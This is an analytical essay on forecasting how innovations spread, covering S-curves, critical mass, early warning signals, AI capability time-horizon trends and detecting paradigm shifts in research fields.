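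Castro and colleagues fitted this model to Spanish data up to 29 March 2020. It matched the past well but gave only a 26 percent chance that the lockdown would produce a peak. The 95 percent range for later cases included both a flattening curve and continued exponential growth. Cases peaked around 18 April, but this doesn't refute the forecast, because Spain tightened the lockdown on 30 March and events with a 26 percent chance often happen.

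Better data would not have solved the problem. Castro and colleagues used their own model to generate error-free data for a lockdown too weak to produce a peak. When they fitted the model to these data, the range of possible outcomes was still wide, and the fit gave a 3 percent chance of a peak. Adding more days of data did not always narrow the range.

A slowdown in the spread of a research method is just as ambiguous. The method may be close to its ceiling, or it may be in a lull that can occur after influentials adopt a method and before imitators do.

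### Is AI progress the early part of an S-curve?

The same argument has arisen over the performance of AI models. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a human expert would need for software tasks that the model completes half the time. From 2019 to 2025, the longest time horizon took a little over six months to double. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* rejects a logistic curve because growth has not slowed and because small changes in early data would produce "wildly different asymptotes" (ceilings).

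Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted a logistic curve to 15 leading models released up to November 2025 and found that it had passed its inflection point in June 2025. The curve's mean squared error was 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential. The comparison is unfair, as Ge and colleagues acknowledge. They fitted their curve to the time horizons themselves, whereas METR had fitted its curve to their logarithms, and both sides scored the curves on the data they had used to fit them.

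Later models provided a better test. A logistic curve has its inflection point at half its ceiling, and GPT-5 had a time horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes in August 2025, so the fitted curve implied a ceiling of less than five hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in early 2026. The measurement was very uncertain, but even the bottom of its 95 percent range, 5.3 hours, was above the implied ceiling.

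Ge and colleagues modeled AI progress as the product of two logistic curves, one for basic language ability and one for reasoning. They argue that a series of S-curves can look exponential as long as new ones keep arriving. Aircraft speed records, for example, rose through several generations of engine and then stopped rising. Their forecast matched METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then leveled off.

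The plateau has not appeared. Mowshowitz (2026) summarises METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. According to this summary, capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and METR saw no bottlenecks or strong diminishing returns. Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also report fast progress in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, but say it is getting harder to measure. METR had warned in May that time horizons above 16 hours were unreliable.

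None of this rules out a later ceiling. Ge and colleagues are right that the curve alone can't show whether another advance as important as reasoning will arrive, but they were much less successful at predicting when growth would slow.

In April 2026, Epoch AI tested how well eight kinds of curve forecast four measures of AI capability. It fitted each curve to the early part of each record, scored its predictions for later models, then added one more observation and repeated the process. It judged the curves mainly on predictions up to six months ahead. On three measures, the best forecasts came from two separate straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for other models, with progress two to three times as fast for reasoning models. On the fourth, a single straight line did best. Epoch AI used the logarithm of time horizons, so a straight line on that measure means exponential growth.

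This is good evidence of acceleration, but none of the eight candidates was an S-curve, so the comparison can't show whether an S-curve would have done better. The winning model also relies on hindsight, since nobody in 2023 could have drawn a separate line for reasoning models.

Another difficulty is that the shape of the curve depends on the unit. In METR's statistical model, each doubling of the time horizon adds a fixed amount to the log-odds that a model completes a given task. Suppose that amount is 1. As the horizon doubles from 15 minutes to 30 minutes and then to one, two and four hours, the success rate on a one-hour task rises from 12 percent to 27, 50, 73 and 88 percent. If the doublings are equally spaced in time, the horizon grows exponentially while the success rate follows an S-shaped logistic curve.

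Task length is also an uneven measure of difficulty. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's results for 26 AI models on 228 tasks. They found that tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take two minutes. Extending a time horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. They don't dispute that time horizons have grown exponentially, but their result makes it hard to conclude much from where a curve bends.

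In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, Alexander (2026) accepts that all exponential growth must end but objects to assuming that it will end now. His example is energy forecasters who predicted, year after year, that growth in solar power was about to level off. He chose this case because the forecasts failed, so it can't show how often such predictions are wrong.

Alexander suggests assuming that a trend nobody understands will last about as long again as it already has. If AI's rapid progress began in 2019, seven years before he wrote, the chance that it ends within two more years is 2/(7 + 2), or 22 percent. The rule is a sensible default, but the result depends on the starting date. Counting from the first reasoning model, in September 2024, gives about 55 percent.

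### Stalling or takeover

If adoption has a critical mass, uncertainty about the ceiling becomes uncertainty about whether the method will stall or take over, and intermediate outcomes may be rare.

The studies of critical mass gave values from 10 to 43 percent. Suppose that every value in this range is equally likely for some new method. Ten of the range's 33 percentage points lie below 20 percent, so a committed group of 20 percent has a 10/33, or 30 percent, chance of having passed the critical mass. For a committed group of 30 percent, the chance is 20/33, or 61 percent. Suppose also that adoption rises to 95 percent after a takeover and otherwise stays where it is.

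| Committed group | Chance of takeover | Adoption if it stalls | Adoption if it takes over | Average forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 30% | 20% | 95% | 43% |
| 30% | 61% | 30% | 95% | 69% |

The average forecast for the smaller group is 43 percent, but adoption will be either 20 or 95 percent. A software company that prepared for 43 percent would have far too many staff or far too few. It would be better off with a plan for each outcome and an estimate of its probability. Castro and colleagues presented their forecast this way, giving first the chance of a peak and then a range of dates for the peak if one occurred.

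The probabilities depend on what is assumed about the critical mass. If values near 25 percent are the most likely and the probability falls steadily to zero at 10 and 43 percent, the two chances become 20 and 72 percent. If there is also a one-in-four chance that the field has no critical mass, the 72 percent falls to 54. These figures apply only to committed supporters, not to everyone who uses the method.

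### Comparison cases and other remedies

The most useful remedy is probably to look at similar methods that were once at the same stage, including those that failed. Suppose a forecaster finds 30 past methods that reached 10 percent of a field within three years, and 12 of them later passed 50 percent. A reasonable starting estimate is then a 40 percent chance that a new method at that stage will also pass 50 percent.

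Thirty cases still leave a 95 percent range of about 22 to 58 percent, and the forecaster has to decide which cases are similar enough to count. The forecaster should choose them by what people could have known at the time, because someone who looks back for "promising" methods will mostly remember the ones that succeeded.

Comparison cases are often better at predicting speed than the ceiling. Muller and Peres explain in *Innovation Diffusion* that forecasters often borrow p and q for a new generation of a product from earlier generations. Several studies found that p and q stay constant across generations while the market grows, though other evidence suggests that adoption has been getting faster. If those studies are right, earlier generations are least useful for estimating the ceiling, which is where forecasters need the most help. Borrowed values of p and q also can't predict when rapid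 growth will start, because two products can have the same values but take off years apart.

A ceiling estimated from one case can help forecast another when the two are closely related. For COVID-19, Baek and colleagues estimated the effective population size in American regions that had passed their peak, then used the results to estimate it in similar regions that had not. Forecasts made this way far ahead of the target date were much better than those made by fitting each region separately. A forecaster could do the same for a statistical method that has spread through one part of biology and has just reached another. But the same innovation can have different ceilings in different places, as hybrid corn did in Iowa and Texas.

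A forecaster can also estimate the ceiling from information outside the adoption record. If 600 of a field's 1,000 researchers collect the kind of data that a method needs, the ceiling is unlikely to be much above 600 unless the method or the field changes. Even a rough estimate is useful for timing. In the example at the start of this section, adoption reaches half its ceiling after 9.2 years if the ceiling is 100 and after 13.8 years if it is 1,000. A forecaster who overestimated the ceiling by half would predict the halfway point less than a year too late, but would still overestimate the final number of users by half.

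Ranges are better than single curves, but they are often too narrow. Modis points out that a quoted error of 10 percent usually refers to a 68 percent confidence level, so the true value should fall outside the range about one time in three. A range calculated from one model also doesn't account for the possibility that the model is wrong. A forecaster can include several models, but has to decide how much weight to give each.

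In January 2026, Cotra predicted that the longest AI time horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with a 60 percent chance that it would fall between 15 and 40. She had already raised her estimate above the long-run trend, which implied a little under 20 hours. By early March, after the 12-hour result, she thought her forecast was much too conservative. That result had a range of 5.3 to 66 hours, wider than the range she had given for December, and such uncertainty limits how useful frequent updates can be.

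Forecasters should also update their estimates when no takeover happens. If a committed group has stayed at 20 percent of a field for years without taking over, its critical mass is probably above 20 percent. If every value from 20 to 43 percent is equally likely, a group that later rises to 30 percent has a 43 percent chance of having passed its critical mass, compared with 61 percent without this update. This is valid only if the group had enough time to succeed.

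## Warning signs before an abrupt change

A forecaster who can't estimate a field's critical mass may still be able to tell that the field is approaching it. Near some tipping points, a system recovers more and more slowly from small disturbances, a pattern called critical slowing down. In a 2009 review, the ecologist Marten Scheffer and colleagues argued that lakes, the climate, financial markets and epileptic brains could all show the same signs before a sudden shift, because systems near such a point behave alike whatever they are made of. Dakos, Boulton and colleagues (2024), in *Tipping point detection and early warnings in climate, ecological, and human systems*, credit that review with popularising the term "early warning signals".

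### Slower recovery and wider swings

Let x be the distance of some measurement from its usual level. The simplest model of recovery is

x(next period) = a × x(this period) + shock

where a is the carry-over from one period to the next. If a is 0.5, only 6 percent of a disturbance remains after four periods. If a is 0.9, 66 percent remains, so each measurement looks much more like the one before it. The correlation between successive measurements, called the lag-1 autocorrelation, equals a in this model.

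The swings also get wider, because old shocks are still fading when new ones arrive. If the shocks have variance s and are independent of one another, the variance V of the measurements must satisfy V = a²V + s, which gives

V = s / (1 − a²)

Raising a from 0.5 to 0.9 takes V from 1.33s to 5.26s, roughly four times as much, although the shocks are no larger.

The magnet model of adoption shows the same effect. With an imitation strength of 2, adoption jumps from 17 to 99 percent when the attraction of the innovation, F, reaches 0.37. Suppose everyone reconsiders once per period, in response to adoption in the previous period. On the way to the jump, the model gives:

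| Attraction F | Share of adopters | Carry-over a | Variance, as a multiple of s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3% | 0.27 | 1.1 |
| 0.20 | 6% | 0.47 | 1.3 |
| 0.30 | 9% | 0.65 | 1.7 |
| 0.36 | 14% | 0.89 | 4.9 |

Most of the increase in variance comes in the last fifth of the approach to an abrupt change, so a forecaster who waits for a clear signal may have little time left.

The signal can also appear when no jump is coming. At an imitation strength of 1.2, this population has no tipping point, but the carry-over reaches 0.96 at the midpoint and the variance is 12 times that of the shocks. That is a stronger warning than any in the table, yet adoption then rises smoothly. Dakos and colleagues likewise note that the usual signals can precede smooth, reversible changes.

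Variance is also a less reliable warning sign when the measurement is a share of papers. If a field publishes 100 papers a quarter, the variance due to chance is about four times as large when a method's share is 14 percent as when it is 3 percent, even if nothing has slowed down.

Researchers usually test for slowing down by removing the long-term trend from a record, sliding a window along what remains, and calculating the autocorrelation and variance in each window. They summarise the trend in each indicator with Kendall's tau, which runs from −1 to 1 and is the share of pairs of values that rise over time minus the share that fall.

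Detecting a rise in autocorrelation takes a lot of data. Ten years of quarterly publication counts contain 40 points, enough for two separate windows of 20. By the usual large-sample formula, even a rise from 0.5 to 0.9 between those windows would be less than two standard errors, so it could be chance.

### Abrupt changes that give no warning

Critical slowing down occurs only when conditions change gradually and small shocks repeatedly disturb the system. A large shock, such as a funder's new rule, can move a stable system to another state without slowing down beforehand. A chance run of small shocks can do the same, especially in a specialist community where three influential people might switch methods in the same year.

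Conditions can also change too fast for a system to keep up, even when the same change would be harmless if it were slower. Dakos and colleagues think such cases could sometimes give a warning. *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings* (Proverbio, Weinans and colleagues, 2026) lists them among the abrupt changes for which theory does not predict a warning.

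Another warning sign, a series of growing bursts, can be absent when the parts of a system are very similar. Krueger and colleagues describe materials made of many fibres, each of which breaks at a certain load. If the fibres differ moderately in strength, they break in larger and larger bursts before the material fails, but if they are identical, the first few breaks can make the whole bundle fail without earlier bursts. By analogy, a research field whose members have similar thresholds for adopting a new paradigm might show few small waves of adoption before a large one.

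### Testing only the systems that collapsed

Dakos and colleagues reviewed 229 papers that looked for early warnings in real data. Of these, 67.8 percent had positive results, only 3.4 percent had negative results, and the rest were mixed or inconclusive. Twelve percent of the papers were from the social sciences, and none of those had negative results.

Dakos and colleagues advise caution about this record because journals prefer positive results and most of the studies examined a system already known to have tipped. Boettiger and Hastings (2012), in *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy*, had shown that selecting such systems can produce misleading warning signs. They simulated animal populations that die out if their numbers fall below a certain level. Conditions never changed, so no population was approaching a tipping point, but 266 out of 1,000 collapsed by chance. Just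 before collapse, many of these 266 showed rising variance and autocorrelation, which were far less common in a random sample of the simulations.

A population that tends to return to its usual size can collapse only through a quick run of losses. During that run, each measurement resembles the last and lies far from the average, which looks like slowing down. These cases shouldn't count as successful forecasts, even though the populations did collapse, because each was still much more likely to recover when the forecast would have been made.

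The error resembles a prosecutor's claim that a defendant must be guilty because few innocent people would match the evidence. Suppose 10 of 100 research fields are about to tip, and a warning appears in 7 of those 10 and in 27 of the other 90. A study of only the fields that tipped would report a 70 percent success rate, but someone who acted on every warning would be right 7 times out of 34, or 21 percent. *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions* (2012), by the same two researchers, recommends measuring the trade-off between missed events and false alarms before relying on any signal.

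Experiments with many copies of a system avoid the selection error because the experimenter also sees the copies that survive. Experiments on whole lakes have also had some success. Krueger and colleagues describe two. In one, warnings appeared more than a year before the lake's food web finished changing. In the other, researchers stopped adding nutrients when the indicators passed preset limits, which reversed a growing algal bloom. In five well-documented shifts in natural lakes, however, the indicators often gave a warning but agreed poorly with one another.

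Proverbio and colleagues ran a more demanding test on honeybees, comparing colonies that collapsed with colonies that survived. They showed that standard models of a colony predict critical slowing down as the death rate of foraging bees rises. In simulations, the signals were much easier to detect in 10,000 days of data than in one year. In real records of hive temperature, autocorrelation and variance showed the expected trends but barely separated the colonies that died from those that lived. A fall in average temperature did slightly better, though it was not a good predictor either.

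The equivalent for a research field would be to check whether variance and autocorrelation predict a takeover better than the method's current share does. If they don't, the forecaster may as well use the share.

### A test on electric cars

In *Early opportunity signals of a tipping point*, Boulton, Buxton and Lenton (2025) ran one of the few detailed tests of warning signs on technology data. They studied electric cars' daily share of advert views on a British car-selling website from 2018 to July 2023. Most of the adverts were for used cars. The share jumped after five events: two government announcements about banning new petrol cars, a fuel shortage and two rises in fuel prices. It took more than six times as long to fall three quarters of the way back in June 2022 as it did in November 2020.

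Autocorrelation and variance rose too, with Kendall's taus of 0.76 and 0.89. Both trends were statistically significant for the whole market but generally not within individual price bands. Boulton and colleagues concluded that public interest was approaching a tipping point and might already have passed it for cheaper cars.

The return times are weak evidence, because there were only five events and they differed in kind. The quickest recovery followed a government announcement, which was over in a day, while the slowest followed a rise in fuel prices, which can last for weeks. Interest may have stayed high in 2022 because petrol stayed expensive. Variance is also hard to interpret when interest is growing. Electric cars' share of enquiries on the site rose from 0.9 percent in 2019 to 7 percent in 2023. If interest always fluctuated by a tenth of its level, that growth alone would multiply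 the variance by about 60.

A referee, Lennart Baumgärtner, raised another difficulty in the public review of Boulton and colleagues' paper. The team had calculated each indicator over a moving two-year window, so neighbouring values shared nearly all their data and a single spike affected hundreds of them. The record yields 1,286 values of each indicator but contains fewer than three separate two-year windows. The team tested significance by shuffling the days at random, which removes all autocorrelation. They replied that this was the purpose of the shuffling, and that the trends held up with different window lengths. A stricter test would use simulated records with high but constant autocorrelation, because the question is whether autocorrelation increased, not whether there was any.

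The second referee, Gianluca Grimalda, thought inferring a switch to an electric market from a few episodes of slow recovery would take "a big leap of faith". The market has since grown quickly without an obvious jump. Broker News' *Used electric car market at tipping point* (2026) reports that a dealer told a trade meeting in July that the used electric market had grown by 32 percent in the first quarter of 2026, after growing by 45 percent in the previous 12 months. Dealers still said the market was "at a tipping point" three years after the data that suggested cheaper cars had passed such a point.

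Some changes are interpreted as warnings only in hindsight. *Abrupt transitions in collaborative social networks* (2018) looked for sudden changes in how clusters join up in networks of film actors, patents and scientific collaborators. It reports an abrupt transition in the film network when a single film from 1988 was added, and interprets this as a warning of the end of the Soviet Union in 1991. The method might detect real changes in networks, but nobody in 1988 could have known from this transition which political event, if any, would follow.

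### Recurrent networks and Transformers

Ustyuzhanin, Trofimova and Zuenko (2026), in *Citations Are Late*, looked for a warning in what researchers write instead of in the statistics of slowing down. Their main case is language processing, where Transformers displaced recurrent networks, which read text one word at a time. The paper that introduced the Transformer appeared in the second quarter of 2017. Between 2016 and 2022, the share of papers using recurrent networks fell from 43 percent to 7 percent, while the share using Transformers rose from zero to 47 percent.

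Ustyuzhanin and colleagues collected 39,116 papers from 2013 to 2022 and selected 23,567 on the relevant topics. They used a cheap language model to record, from each title and abstract, what kind of method the paper used, whether it relied on the incumbent paradigm (here recurrent networks), whether it disputed that paradigm, and whether it reported the paradigm's limitations. From these records they calculated four quarterly signals: reliance, dispute, limitations, and "surprise", which measures how much the mix of methods had changed since the previous quarter. Before running the test, they decided to count a detection when a signal stayed more than two standard deviations above its early average for two consecutive quarters.

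Only reliance passed the test, in the first quarter of 2016, five quarters before the Transformer paper. Ustyuzhanin and colleagues call this detection "anticipatory", but the rule had detected the success of the old paradigm. Reliance on recurrent networks had risen from an average of about 20 percent to 62 percent, and the rule would have given the same result if nobody had invented the Transformer. A forecaster who received this alert in early 2016 would most naturally have predicted that recurrent networks would keep spreading.

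Reliance did peak in that quarter, but nobody could have known this at the time. The estimate for the next quarter was about 55 percent, and with only 97 papers in the peak quarter, a drop of 7 points could easily be due to chance. To detect decline, the rule would have to require a sustained fall from a peak, so it would give a later date.

Even the date of the rise is uncertain. Ustyuzhanin and colleagues tried 108 versions of the rule, and the 74 percent that detected anything gave dates from the first quarter of 2015 to the first quarter of 2016. Each version could detect a rise only after its baseline period, and these periods ended between late 2014 and late 2015. The detected dates therefore cover the same range as the earliest possible dates, so they may depend more on where the baseline ended than on when researchers changed their habits.

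The main result is a lead of 25 quarters over the disruption index. Twenty of those quarters are waiting time, because the version of the index used needs five years of later citations and so could not score the Transformer paper until the second quarter of 2022. Anyone who read the paper in the quarter it came out and thought it important also had a lead of 20 quarters. The comparison therefore provides little evidence about forecasting, but it is a good reason not to monitor a field with a five-year citation index, especially as the index stayed near zero throughout the change.

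Their second case was computer vision, where deep networks replaced hand-designed image features. The share of papers using the older features fell from 45 percent in 2010 to 1 percent in 2019. This time the first signal was dispute, which came one quarter after AlexNet, so Ustyuzhanin and colleagues call this detection contemporaneous. Surprise and limitations followed a year or more later. Reliance on the older features only declined, so a rule that looks for increases could not detect this change.

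A different signal came first in each field, and a forecaster would not have known which one to watch. Using four signals also makes false alarms more likely. If each had an independent 10 percent chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one would be 34 percent. However, none of the four signals passed the test in a comparison set of language papers on topics that did not depend on the choice of method. The comparison set for vision did produce detections, but they were later and weaker.

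Ustyuzhanin and colleagues acknowledge that they chose both cases because the paradigm shifts are well documented, the kind of selection Boettiger and Hastings warned about. The language model was also trained on text written after both shifts, so it may recognise early signs that a reader in 2015 would have missed. They required the model to quote evidence from each abstract, and an audit of 38 positive answers in the language case found support for all of them, which limits the hindsight problem but doesn't remove it.

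The study is more convincing as a way of measuring adoption. Two people independently labelled about 100 abstracts. When both thought the question applied, they agreed 92 percent of the time on whether a paper relied on recurrent networks or had moved away from them. The language models' majority answer matched the final human labels in 88 percent of such papers. Counting the word "transformer" would have missed about three quarters of the papers that had moved away, and would have been impossible before the word was in use. Running the language models on both fields cost less than $11. A forecaster could use the method to track the share of a field that relies on its main paradigm each quarter, with almost no delay, which citations do not allow.

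### Topics that do not yet have a name

Earlier work on research trends tested its predictions on many more cases. Salatino (2018), in *Early Detection of Research Trends*, tried to detect new topics in computer science before researchers had agreed on a name for them. He first compared the period before new topics appeared with the same period around established topics. Before a new topic appeared, the existing areas it would draw on appeared together in the same papers more and more often. His examples include deep learning, cloud computing and the Semantic Web.

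Salatino then built a system called Augur to predict new topics from existing ones. It links existing topics that appear in the same papers, measures how quickly each link is growing, and picks out groups of topics whose links are growing together. Each group is a prediction that a new topic will emerge from that combination. He compared the groups with 1,408 topics that first appeared between 2000 and 2011. Augur outperformed four other ways of finding groups in both precision (the share of its predictions that matched a new topic) and recall (the share of new topics that it predicted).

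This test measures precision, so it counts the false alarms that are missing from a study of two famous successes. Augur outperformed the four alternatives, but it may still not be accurate enough to act on. Its performance fell in the last years of the test. The matching was also generous in one respect, since one group could match several new topics and one topic could match several groups.

Augur also predicts only that a topic will appear. Forecasting a new paradigm, such as the Transformer, is harder because it requires predicting whether a method will take over, and most new topics never displace anything. The Transformer also didn't need a new combination of fields, since it came from within language processing and competed with a method that did the same job.

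Ustyuzhanin and colleagues suggest testing their method on an unresolved shift in a distant discipline. That would remove the benefit of hindsight, but the method could still succeed or fail on a single case by luck. A better test would be to choose the alarm rule now, apply it unchanged to several hundred subfields for five years, and count how many alarms were not followed by a paradigm change. The language model cost less than $11 for two fields, so its cost would not be an obstacle.
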